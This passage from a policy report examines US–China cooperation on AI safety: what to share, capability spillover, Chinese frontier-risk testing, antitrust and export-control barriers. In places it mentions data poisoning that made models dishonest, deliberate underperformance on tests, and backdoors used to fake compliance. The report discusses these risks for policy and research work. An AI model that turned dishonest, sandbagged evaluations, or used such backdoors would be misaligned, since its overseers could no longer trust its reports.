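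The companies' position is harder still, because each competes mainly with other American companies. Suppose a developer is seven months ahead of the best Chinese company but only one month ahead of its closest American rival. If it delays a model by three months, the country keeps most of its lead but the company loses first place. It can't use the national lead by itself, which is why Amodei's plan also calls for coordination among American companies.

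Supporters can reply that a close race would be worse. A company under pressure from both sides would have even less room for caution, and a government afraid of falling behind would hesitate to regulate it. The race models support this argument, but only if the leader uses its lead to be more cautious. In the Intelligence Rising games, teams never delayed deployment because of an immediate safety concern, even when they could have.

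A government could reduce the temptation by deciding in advance how to use the lead. For example, it might require that whenever independent testers put the lead above six months, developers use at least two of those months to test each major new model before deploying it. Amodei's rule in September set only a maximum, the point beyond which slowing down would let China overtake. A minimum would answer Qian's question about how far ahead is far enough, and would let Beijing check whether Washington was using its lead for safety.

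## Choosing what to share

Officials and developers need a way to judge each proposal separately, because exchanges can range from a page of definitions to working code. A general policy for or against cooperation doesn't settle what a developer with a lead should tell a rival's engineers who ask how it tests its models.

### Four ways an exchange can go wrong

Bucknall and colleagues describe four risks that a state runs when it works with a rival on technical safety research:

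- *Advancing the global frontier.* Safety work may also make the best models better at other things. Such a by-product is a capability spillover. A state that wanted the new ability to itself would lose by it, and a dangerous ability is dangerous in anyone's hands.
- *Helping the rival more than oneself.* If neither side knew a method, both gain and the gap between them stays the same. If the leader already uses it, only the rival gains.
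- *Exposing sensitive information.* Researchers who estimate what an AI attack could do to a power grid need to know the grid's weak points, which a state may not want to show a rival.
- *Giving the rival an opening to do harm.* A partner could hide a backdoor (a secret way in) in jointly written software, or use shared computers for something else.

They apply these risks to four areas where people have proposed cooperation or already begun it.

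| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification research (ways to check claims about a model or data centre) | Minimal: it confirms what a system is like without improving it | Minimal: both sides can agree in advance what to check | Minimal to moderate: checks built into chips may require details of the chips | Minimal to moderate: a partner could hide a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
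| Shared protocols (written procedures and standards) | Minimal: they record existing knowledge | Minimal: they can keep to what both sides know | Minimal: they can leave out national security topics | Minimal: nobody handles a model, though states have bent standards to suit themselves |
| Infrastructure (shared computers and software) | Minimal to moderate: it is useful for other research too | Minimal to moderate: the rival could use it, but partners might notice | Moderate: it may reveal existing national systems | Moderate: partners could misuse computers or plant backdoors |
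| Evaluations (tests of what models can do) | Minimal to moderate: tests measure ability, but some include ways to draw more of it out | Minimal to moderate: the rival could learn those ways | Moderate: weapons tests need specialist knowledge | Minimal to moderate: the risk is higher if the rival gets access to a model |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification research and protocols are the easier areas, but they don't advise against cooperating on the other two.

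Evaluations are harder to share because explaining how to test a model well can also show a rival how to improve its own. A model may fail a task when asked plainly but succeed when the request is worded differently, so testers use *elicitation*, techniques for drawing out a model's best performance. Telling earlier language models to "think step by step" made them much better at many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products.

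Each area includes safer and riskier choices. Sharing software for running tests, such as the British government's Inspect, gives away little, while a jointly owned computing cluster could give away a lot. Rivals could also compare ways of testing the systems that monitor a model, which reveals less than testing the model itself. If they write verification software together, they can publish the code and pay outsiders to look for backdoors.

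The ratings are judgements, and several of the reasons for them are only that the partners *could* avoid a danger. "Minimal" therefore describes a carefully designed project, not necessarily a typical one.

A bigger limitation is that the paper deliberately leaves out the benefits. Suppose a shared glossary adds 1 point of risk for a country and 2 points of safety, while a joint testing method adds 3 points of risk and 10 of safety. A ranking by risk puts the glossary first, although its net benefit is only 1 point and the testing method's is 7. Protocols may rate so well partly because the two sides exchange so little. The test is more useful for finding the part of a proposal that needs redesigning than for choosing between proposals.

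### When safety work makes models more capable

The standard example of capability spillover is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the ones they preferred. This can teach the model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes the model more useful. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) adds that a developer can use the same method to instil any values it chooses, including Chinese Communist Party ideology.

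Spillover can also be indirect. RAND notes that a test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks could be used to train a model that does. Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, has occasionally inspired more efficient designs. These designs are no safer, but they help developers who are short of chips, as Chinese developers are. Nobody could have measured the gain in efficiency when the research first appeared.

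Sharing a safety method may lead a rival to use AI in riskier ways even if the method has no spillover, as in the race model of Stafford and colleagues. RAND compares this to giving a driver seatbelts and better brakes. An army, for example, might trust a slightly safer but still unreliable model with work it would not otherwise have given to AI. The four risks only partly cover this, so an official should also ask what the rival will do with its systems once it thinks they are safer.

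RAND accepts that China's researchers would probably discover most of the same methods anyway, but argues that a few months' delay could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. This argument is weaker for methods that several laboratories have already found independently, since keeping those secret gains little time.

### The locks on nuclear weapons

Permissive action links (PALs) are locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without a code. In the early 1960s the United States kept many nuclear weapons in Europe, where a rogue officer, an ally or an invading army might have seized them. The Executive Office of the President's *NSA, Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO Memorandum No. 160* (1962) sets out a crash programme to fit these weapons with locks. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, had proposed the programme. An early PAL was an electromechanical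 switch with a four-digit code. The American military had long resisted the idea, partly because a faulty lock might disable a weapon in a crisis.

At about the same time, the United States shared basic PAL designs with the Soviet Union. According to Bucknall and colleagues, who draw on a 2024 study by Jeffrey Ding, the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. The Americans could describe what the lock did and roughly how it worked while keeping warhead designs and codes secret. Soviet engineers still had to fit locks to their own weapons.

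The exchange was worthwhile for the United States because a launch by a rogue Soviet officer could have killed millions of Americans, while a lock doesn't make a weapon more powerful or accurate. It is hard to show that the exchange prevented a launch, since Soviet leaders had their own reasons to stop officers from firing without orders. But the United States gave up so little that even a small reduction in the danger would have justified the exchange.

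The United States later decided not to share the lock technology with Pakistan. RAND reports that American policymakers feared Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it could control them better, which might increase the overall risk. America's experience partly supports this fear, because the locks allowed it to spread its weapons more widely across Europe.

RAND also credits earlier contact between American and Soviet experts, and thinks a lack of such contact hampered later efforts to share with China and Pakistan. That is a reason to start talking to Chinese engineers about uncontroversial subjects before there is something urgent to share, although the evidence comes from only a few cases.

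Few AI safety methods can be separated from the rest of the system as easily as a PAL. The lock controls access to the weapon without changing the explosive, whereas RLHF changes the model itself. The closest equivalents are controls around a model, such as a rule that two people must approve any copying of its parameters, or a switch that cuts off an agent's network access.

### A common definition of an AI incident

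The two governments need a shared understanding of what to report through the incident channel they agreed to in September. Bucknall and colleagues include incident standards among the protocols. Such a standard would have to state which types of event count, how serious they must be, and what information each side should pass on and to whom.

Writing a definition doesn't improve anyone's models, so it neither advances the frontier nor helps a rival catch up. Negotiators could reveal secrets through the examples they use. Each party could also do harm by trying to draft the definition so that it includes the other's likely accidents and excludes its own.

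Language is a bigger problem, because Chinese has a single word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that the Party's political goals are central to its aims for AI, and that the Cyberspace Administration, which issues safety standards, is under the Party's propaganda department. A loose definition of an incident might therefore cover a chatbot insulting a Chinese leader. The negotiators could avoid this by counting only physical damage, break-ins and loss of control that affect the other country, while leaving each government free to define incidents more broadly at home.

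They would have existing work to build on. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University have held 12 rounds of talks on AI since 2019, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. They publish a glossary, last updated in January 2026, that gives American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side, so readers can see where the two differ without either side having to accept the other's definition. China also has practical experience with incident reporting. RAND noted in 2025 that all three of China's AI regulations required some form of it. China's newer guidelines for AI emergencies mention the risks of the most advanced models only briefly, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #23*.

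The governments could publish the definition and some invented examples. They could privately test it on real cases, starting with the published findings on the Hugging Face attack. Neither should reveal full system logs, unfixed flaws, or how it detects break-ins. If the other side stops asking whether an event meets the definition and starts asking how officials discovered it or which flaw made it possible, the exchange is starting to leak sensitive information.

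### A joint test for help with biological weapons

The most informative tests measure *uplift*, how much a model adds to what people could do without it. Researchers give untrained people a set of tasks, let half the people use the model, and compare how far each group gets. In cheaper tests, researchers just ask the model questions.

China has been slower to treat this danger as a priority. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a Chinese white paper on arms control mentioned the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals but not AI's other possible uses in weapons of mass destruction. But in September 2026, *AI Safety in China* reported that the country's AI regulator had raised the combination of AI and biology as a risk.

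A "joint" test does badly on the four risks if scientists from both countries write the questions together and try them on both countries' models. The questions and marking scheme would contain expert knowledge about dangerous pathogens, and a developer could train a model on them to provide the help they are meant to detect. Each side would learn the other's elicitation techniques and might need access to the other's models with the safeguards switched off. A weapons programme could even use the scoring method to check whether its own model was improving.

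A parallel test would avoid most of this. The two governments would agree on a design, and each would test its own country's models with its own questions. They could practise together on a harmless laboratory task to check that they scored people's work the same way. But each side would have to take the other's results on trust. Bucknall and colleagues mention early demonstrations of secure systems that keep test questions private, which might eventually let one side run its questions on the other's model without revealing them.

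| Who could see it | What it could include |
|---|---|
| The public | The broad abilities tested, the number of participants, and results in wide bands such as "little added help" |
| The two governments | The design of the study, the harmless practice tasks and how to score them, and the general signs that led testers to look more closely |
| Only the side that holds it | Questions and answers about real pathogens, elicitation techniques, and models without safeguards |

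UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows what the public version can look like. It says that models now outperform experts with doctorates at solving problems in laboratory work. Publishing that finding alerts other governments to the danger without giving terrorists instructions. Testers need to take more care when naming models. If they announced that a particular open-weight model gave substantial help, criminals would know which one to download, so testers should warn the developer and the other government first.

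A request to see the questions that models answered correctly would be a clear sign of a leak. If the governments exchanged questions, each could include a few invented ones with false answers. A later model that repeated those false answers would probably have been trained on the test.

### A training method that makes models safer and more useful

Suppose an American developer finds a new method that, like RLHF, makes models both safer and more capable. When the developer tries it on an open-weight model, the share of dangerous requests that get harmful answers falls from 20 to 15 percent, and the share of tasks the model completes rises from 50 to 51 percent. In relative terms, these invented results match Sheehan's example, 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable.

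The value of the 2 percent gain depends on how fast models are already improving. If Chinese models' scores on the same tasks rise by 4 percent a month, the method saves Chinese developers about two weeks. If American models already use it, the American lead shrinks by those two weeks. If neither side uses it yet, both can adopt it and the lead stays the same. Two weeks is small compared with a seven-month lead, but ten such methods would shorten it by five months. Whoever approves these exchanges should therefore track the total loss as well as judge each method separately.

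A developer can sometimes share part of a method and withhold the rest. *Safe RLHF* (2023), by Josef Dai and colleagues at Peking University, trains one scoring model to judge how helpful an answer is and another to judge how harmful it is. A developer that worked this way could explain how it trains the harm model without discussing the helpfulness model. Chinese researchers already publish work on the basic idea, as this paper shows, so American secrecy about it would protect very little.

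If a method can't be split, the developer has few options between sharing it and withholding it. The idea behind a PAL was useful only for controlling a weapon, but the idea behind a training method may be its most valuable part, because skilled engineers who know the idea works can often rebuild the method without seeing the code. The developer could publish safety results from before and after the method was applied, and privately describe the kinds of failure that became rarer. It should keep the recipe, data and code to itself unless the spillover is small enough that it would be willing to publish them.

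The clearest sign of a leak would be Chinese models that improved at the tasks the method helps with but accepted as many dangerous requests as before. That would suggest that their developers had taken only the part that improves performance. This sign would come late, however. An earlier warning would be a Chinese team that asked mostly about the cost and speed of training and showed little interest in the failures.

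### What the two sides already publish and do together

American and Chinese scientists already write papers on AI safety together, and they have agreed on a broad research agenda, the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. China Focus reports that 88 people from 11 countries signed the document, published in mid-2025 after a conference that Singapore's government hosted. It divides the research into three areas: building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them after release. The agenda lists problems, not solutions, so publishing it gives away almost nothing, but it won't make models safer until someone does the research.

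The International AI Safety Report reviews what scientists know about AI's abilities and risks. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, took part in its interim version in 2024. More than 100 experts from over 30 countries and international organisations compiled the 2026 edition (Liu and Yuan, 2026, *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report*). Contributors include Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). At least 12 companies had published plans for testing and controlling their most advanced models, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to an update to the previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Officials writing a shared protocol could start by comparing those plans.

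Scientists from both countries also meet without their governments. At a session of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on five red lines for AI, including copying itself without human approval and helping to develop weapons. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that in July 2025 leading Chinese and foreign scientists signed a "Shanghai Consensus" that called for red lines and for research into systems that are safe by design.

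In the China Focus essay, Yaqi Li argues that research cooperation intensified in 2025 and 2026 while cooperation between the governments collapsed. His list of meetings and documents shows that research cooperation survived, but he doesn't measure whether it grew. He also concedes that little of it reaches policymakers. For example, the American standards agency has no procedure for adopting definitions from the Brookings–Tsinghua glossary. Many of the Chinese institutions are close to the state, so foreign partners can't easily tell whether a colleague there is giving his own opinion. A 2025 Carnegie Endowment study concluded that Beijing backed China's counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes mainly to take part in global discussions.

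### China's tests for extreme risks

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research centre, publishes some of the most detailed Chinese work on dangerous AI abilities. Its first set of tests, in 2025, covered seven risks, including biological and chemical weapons. A February update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), covered five: cyberattacks, manipulation, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. The researchers tested 13 models, eight Chinese and five American, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

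The cyberattack tests used 32 simulated environments and a separate set of hacking exercises. In the hacking exercises, models quickly solved easy and moderately difficult problems but failed those that required long planning, and they rarely recovered after a mistake. In the deception experiments, making as little as 1 to 5 percent of a model's training examples misleading could make it dishonest about unrelated subjects. The models date from 2025 and early 2026, so these results are weak evidence about current ones, but the methods remain useful.

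The Shanghai team also publishes remedies, which differ in how much advantage they would give a rival. One training method reduced models' susceptibility to manipulation by up to 62 percent without harming their general abilities, which is close to an ideal result on Sheehan's test. Another remedy sets an attacking AI against a defending one to find and repair flaws in software. This strengthens defences, but a better attacker built for the exercise could also be used in real attacks.

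Other Chinese organisations test models. Concordia AI publishes risk scores for Chinese and American models. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the highest score on record rose by 50 percent in a year for loss of control and by 38 percent for biological risks. Scores for the GPT and Claude models stayed consistently low, while DeepSeek's rose and then fell. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, added frontier risks to its safety benchmark in February 2026. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how the academy invites companies to register for assessment.

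Developers have been less forthcoming. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that had signed safety commitments at the Seoul summit had fulfilled them, though it called compliance patchy worldwide. For now, Americans will often learn more about how a Chinese model behaves from Chinese testers than from its developer.

### Publishing openly or telling only the rival

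Anything a government publishes reaches its rival, so Washington can't safely publish what it wouldn't tell Beijing in private. The choice between publication and private exchange therefore arises only for information that a government is willing to share with its rival, and it depends mostly on who else would see that information.

A private exchange is better if criminals could use the information. If American testers found a trick that defeats the safeguards of both countries' models, they could warn Chinese officials, who could alert their own developers before anyone else learned of it. The warning would help both governments against a shared threat without giving either a better model.

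If criminals couldn't use a piece of safety research, publishing it is usually better than sharing it privately with a rival. Outsiders can check the work and correct mistakes, and developers in every country can use it. Nobody has to wonder what else officials revealed in private, and the rival gets no access to computers or unfinished software. Export-control law also tends to restrict published research less than private transfers of technology.

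Publication is harder to stop, though, because officials can't withdraw a paper that people have already copied. They can end a private exchange when they notice a worrying pattern of questions, before it reaches the next level of detail. Readers of a paper also can't ask the follow-up questions that Sheehan values.

Engineers from the two sides could meet to discuss what each has already published. An American tester could ask the Shanghai team why its February update contained no new biological tests, or how it made sure that models weren't deliberately underperforming. The answers would show how carefully the team had worked, and neither side would need to share anything secret.

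## Who should sign: companies, two governments or many

Engineers from rival countries can discuss published work without signing anything, but a promise to test a model, delay it or stop training it needs a signatory who can keep it. A company can change its own training, testing and release, but it can't bind its competitors, offer China chips or lower tariffs, or inspect a data centre abroad. A government can do more, but it moves slowly and often knows less about the models than their developers do.

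| Who signs | What they can promise | How they can check | How they can enforce | What they can trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company | Its own training, testing, security and releases | Its own records, and any outside evaluators it lets in | Internal rules, which it can rewrite | Its research and access to its models |
| Several companies in one country | Common tests and, if the law allows, a common pace | Whatever members agree to show each other | Expulsion and bad publicity | Warnings and test methods |
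| Scientists and former officials | Nothing on anyone else's behalf | Each other's published work | Reputation | Ideas, and early news of how the other side thinks |
| Two governments | Limits on their companies and armed forces | Inspection at home, intelligence, and any inspection the rival accepts | Law at home, sanctions or withdrawal abroad | Chips, tariffs and matching limits |
| Many governments | Common minimum rules | Members' reports, or an agency if they create one | Exclusion or trade measures, if the strongest members agree | Technology, finance and a say over the rules |

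In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares governments to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He writes that in four years, models went from barely managing a line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. Congress has moved slowly. A leading House bill on advanced AI, the FRONTIER Act, was still being rewritten on 1 December 2026, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Governments also rely on companies for facts. The most detailed public accounts of the Hugging Face attack came from OpenAI and the private evaluators METR and Redwood Research.

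But only a government can stop a developer that doesn't want to stop. In June 2026 Amodei asked the US government to use that power. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Axios expected critics to say that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own position.

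A US president's power to make a lasting agreement is limited too. The next president can drop an executive agreement, and a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Congress can also limit what a president can offer in negotiations. According to Lau and colleagues, lawmakers want to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, and one proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China.

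### How company promises have fared

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a plan by the next summit, in February 2025, stating what level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. Zhipu was the only mainland Chinese company among the first 16; 01.AI and MiniMax joined later.

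By March 2025 METR had counted 12 companies with published plans, none of them Chinese. All 12 were signatories, so eight of the 20 had missed the deadline. Even those 12 chose their own thresholds, and they decide for themselves whether a model has crossed one. The commitments include no penalty for getting this wrong.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a separate set of safety commitments drawn up by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China. They promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, protect data and be more open about what their models can do. Much of this resembles the Seoul commitments, but the Chinese text sets no level of risk at which a company must stop. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the government think tank that tests Chinese models, runs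 the alliance's secretariat. Beijing could fairly easily turn these promises into requirements, so outsiders can't treat them as purely private.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, the American companies' own body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In 2025 its members agreed to tell each other about flaws, threats and dangerous abilities in their models. No Chinese company is a party to that agreement, so an American developer that finds a jailbreak that works on everyone's models has no established way to warn a Chinese developer such as Zhipu.

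Anthropic made the most demanding promise. From 2023 its safety policy committed it to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards for a model, whatever its competitors were doing. A new version dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company has a reasonable case, since pausing alone might send its customers to a less careful rival. But its restraint now depends on how other companies behave, and it made the change without needing anyone's consent.

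Companies sometimes slow down without signing anything. As Roytburg reports, Sam Altman told the UN Security Council in September that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again. Nobody outside OpenAI could have required that slowdown or can decide how long the next one should last.

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and the maker of Grok. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it morally binding, but it has no legal force. None of the reported terms limits how fast a company may develop AI.

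Companies have generally been more willing to publish plans, accept auditors and exchange warnings than to stop work. A foreign government should give more weight to a company's promise to do those things than to its promise to stop work, which it should ask to have backed by law.

### From Amodei's essay to a lawsuit

The three steps in Amodei's September essay need different signatories. A company can admit outside evaluators on its own. Anthropic committed to giving them permanent, employee-like access, and Altman said OpenAI would match it. Coordinating on pace requires several companies, and coordinating with authoritarian states requires governments.

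For the middle step, Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss joint limits on the pace of development. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours.

OpenAI then said it would not wait. On 15 September its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and that they needed no waiver to do so. He cited airlines as a precedent for competitors helping each other on safety (NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*). According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, the talks seemed to be about safety work, not a wider agreement to slow down. The three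 were also planning an industry standards body, and Altman reportedly told staff that they would have to create it without relying on the US government to lead (Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*).

Three days after Lehane spoke, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. They allege that the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, and they want an injunction and triple damages. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint contains no leaked documents and that the plaintiffs do not claim the safety worries are fake. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's response as acceptance, and they cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

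A court may well find that publicly supporting the same idea does not amount to an agreement. But the case shows why company lawyers would be nervous about a real one.

### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts almost automatically condemn some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output. They judge most others by weighing harms to competition against benefits to it. An agreement among the leading developers to delay releasing better models is uncomfortably close to a limit on output.

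A safety motive may not protect companies from antitrust law if they agree to limit competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had banned its members from bidding competitively and argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI developers would be making much the same argument if they defended a joint slowdown by saying that competition makes models dangerous.

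In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. The case shows that antitrust law covers competition to develop products as well as to sell them. It is an imperfect precedent for an AI slowdown, because the carmakers' alleged agreement delayed a safety improvement, whereas an AI slowdown would delay a possible danger.

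Lehane's claim is therefore plausible for some work and weak for other work. Companies that exchange jailbreaks or agree on how to score a test can each still release whatever they like. Antitrust lawyer Evan Miller thinks they have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. They can ask the Justice Department to state in advance whether it would challenge a plan, and a 1993 law limits the damages that registered joint research projects risk. A joint limit on training is much harder to defend. AI companies seem to know this, since they had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

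Even a common safety test can affect competition, because a company that helps set the pass mark has some influence over when a competitor's model reaches the market. *The "Safety" Cartel*, by aicentral, makes this point and notes that in December 2024 the Biden administration withdrew the US antitrust agencies' guidelines for collaboration between competitors. The agencies had not replaced them by July 2026.

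Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption and compared them to digging a moat. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request a ruse. All three have a point, because a slowdown that every leading company obeyed would also protect those companies' positions, which is a reason to let someone else write the terms.

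A narrower bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. It would help companies warn each other, but it would not give them an antitrust exemption for slowing down. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. The defence bill then stalled in the Senate.

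A 2015 law already gives companies some protection when they share technical signs of a cyberattack. The law expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026).

### Dealing with a Chinese developer

An agreement that included Chinese companies would face antitrust problems in China as well as the United States. China's Anti-Monopoly Law bans competitors from agreeing to restrict the development of new technology or products. A joint slowdown between OpenAI and Alibaba could therefore be illegal in both countries unless both governments approved it.

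American export controls apply even when nobody agrees to slow down. They cover technical information as well as goods. If an American engineer emails an unpublished method to China, or explains it to a Chinese citizen in California who isn't a permanent resident, the engineer's employer may be exporting it. Whether the employer needs a licence depends on the information, who receives it and what they will do with it. The rules generally don't cover published material.

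Export controls can make it awkward for companies to cooperate on safety, as Zhipu's case shows. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments alongside OpenAI and Google, but in January 2025 the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans may not supply without a licence. An American signatory would probably need a licence to send Zhipu an unpublished testing method, even to help it keep its Seoul commitments. Buying from Zhipu is easier, and Global Times (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud service began offering Zhipu's GLM-5.3 model to customers in October.

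China is now building controls of its own. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed restrictions on 23 AI technologies. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that a developer would need a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of a model that meets any one of these conditions:

- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it.
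- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten in certain abilities.

No released Chinese model was thought to have met the first condition by 20 October, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The largest had used about a fifth of the amount set by that condition. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, had passed two trillion parameters. The ranking condition is vaguer and could cover many more models, because the draft counts safety, efficiency and how widely people use a model, without specifying who would do the ranking.

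The rules matter for safety exchanges because they treat different ways of sharing the same knowledge differently.

| What a Chinese developer wants to do | Position under the draft |
|---|---|
| Discuss research it has already published, or weights it has already released | Exempt |
| Let Americans test a model through an online service | Outside the controls |
| Give an American tester the unpublished weights of a covered model | Licence required |
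| Do joint research that draws on foreign resources, or help write international standards | Possibly an automatic licence |
| Share advanced tools for finding software flaws | Licence required above certain performance levels |
| Send abroad advanced tools for writing malicious code that can attack critical systems | Banned |

These rules would mostly not apply to the parallel tests and published results favoured in the previous section, but they would apply to an American team that wanted to examine the internals of a closed Chinese model.

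The proposal is only partly in force. Since 16 October, Chinese companies have had to register before they export any listed technology, including by licensing it to a foreign user. The bans and licences were still only proposed when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) described them on 3 December. In November, the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal warned clients not to count on the promised automatic licences until the final rules appear.

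Beijing gives safety as the reason for its planned AI export curbs. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) quotes a commerce ministry statement about preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control. ChinaTalk notes that China has recently used the same export catalogue to list technologies, such as rare-earth processing, where other countries' dependence gives it leverage. Both motives are believable. Stopping a company from exporting automated hacking tools reduces a shared danger, while restricting chip designs mainly protects an industry.

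### How far Chinese companies can act alone

In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents and had moved to Singapore. Chinese authorities reviewed the sale and had it reversed. According to ChinaTalk, the October proposal would require export licences for such deals, so moving its headquarters abroad would not free a company from Chinese control.

A 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. An American developer should therefore assume that the Chinese government can learn anything the developer tells a Chinese company, and can stop that company from keeping a promise.

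Companies still have considerable freedom to act. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments, and developers decide when to release many of their models. In October the Linux Foundation, an American non-profit that hosts shared software projects, announced new projects from both OpenAI and Alibaba, according to Global Times. Neither company had to share anything privately with the other. Alibaba's project provides isolated environments for running agents, which is useful for safety.

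Chinese companies can probably cooperate through published research and common standards as long as Beijing doesn't object. They can't credibly promise to hold back a model that the state wants, or to let foreigners inspect a data centre. The American government can overrule its companies too. But Amodei and Altman could publicly urge a slowdown that their president opposed, and it is hard to imagine the head of a Chinese company doing that.

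### Scientists, former officials and testing institutes

Scientists can also hold talks that don't commit any company or government. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, the track 2 talks that produced the five red lines in Beijing, have also met in Britain, Venice and Shanghai since October 2023. China Focus notes that many of the scientists who take part advise their own governments. The Shanghai meeting, in July 2025, dealt with deception by AI systems. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have both won computer science's highest prize, attended.

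Private funding helps such talks survive. Two foundations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, pay for the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua, so neither government can end it by cutting funds. Yaqi Li contrasts this with American and Chinese cooperation on climate, which depended on senior politicians and shrank when they withdrew support. Li wants American officials to treat the talks as a source of intelligence about Chinese thinking.

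That advice is sensible, but the Americans who attend track 2 talks mostly work in different institutions from those who brief Congress on China. Li suggests liaison staff to carry the results to the two countries' standards bodies.

Track 1.5 talks get ideas to governments faster than track 2 talks because serving officials attend, usually without authority to negotiate. An official can hear how the other side reacts to an idea before a minister has to defend it. But participants speak more carefully when officials are in the room, and a government can cancel the meeting over an unrelated dispute. Track 1.5 is therefore better suited to proposals that have already been drafted, while technical disagreements are easier to discuss in track 2.

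Government testing institutes have direct access to unreleased models, which diplomats and most scientists lack. By aicentral's count, the American institute has completed more than 40 evaluations of advanced models, many before release. It can tell negotiators what a promise would mean in practice, but it has no power to order companies to keep their promises.

It also has no obvious Chinese counterpart. The Chinese network that launched in February 2025 is a loose coalition that includes some government agencies. An American tester might have to deal with the Shanghai laboratory on one subject and a ministry's think tank on another. Politics has also narrowed the American side's role. In 2025 Washington dropped the word "safety" from its institute's name, and the international network of such institutes dropped it from its own.

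### Two governments

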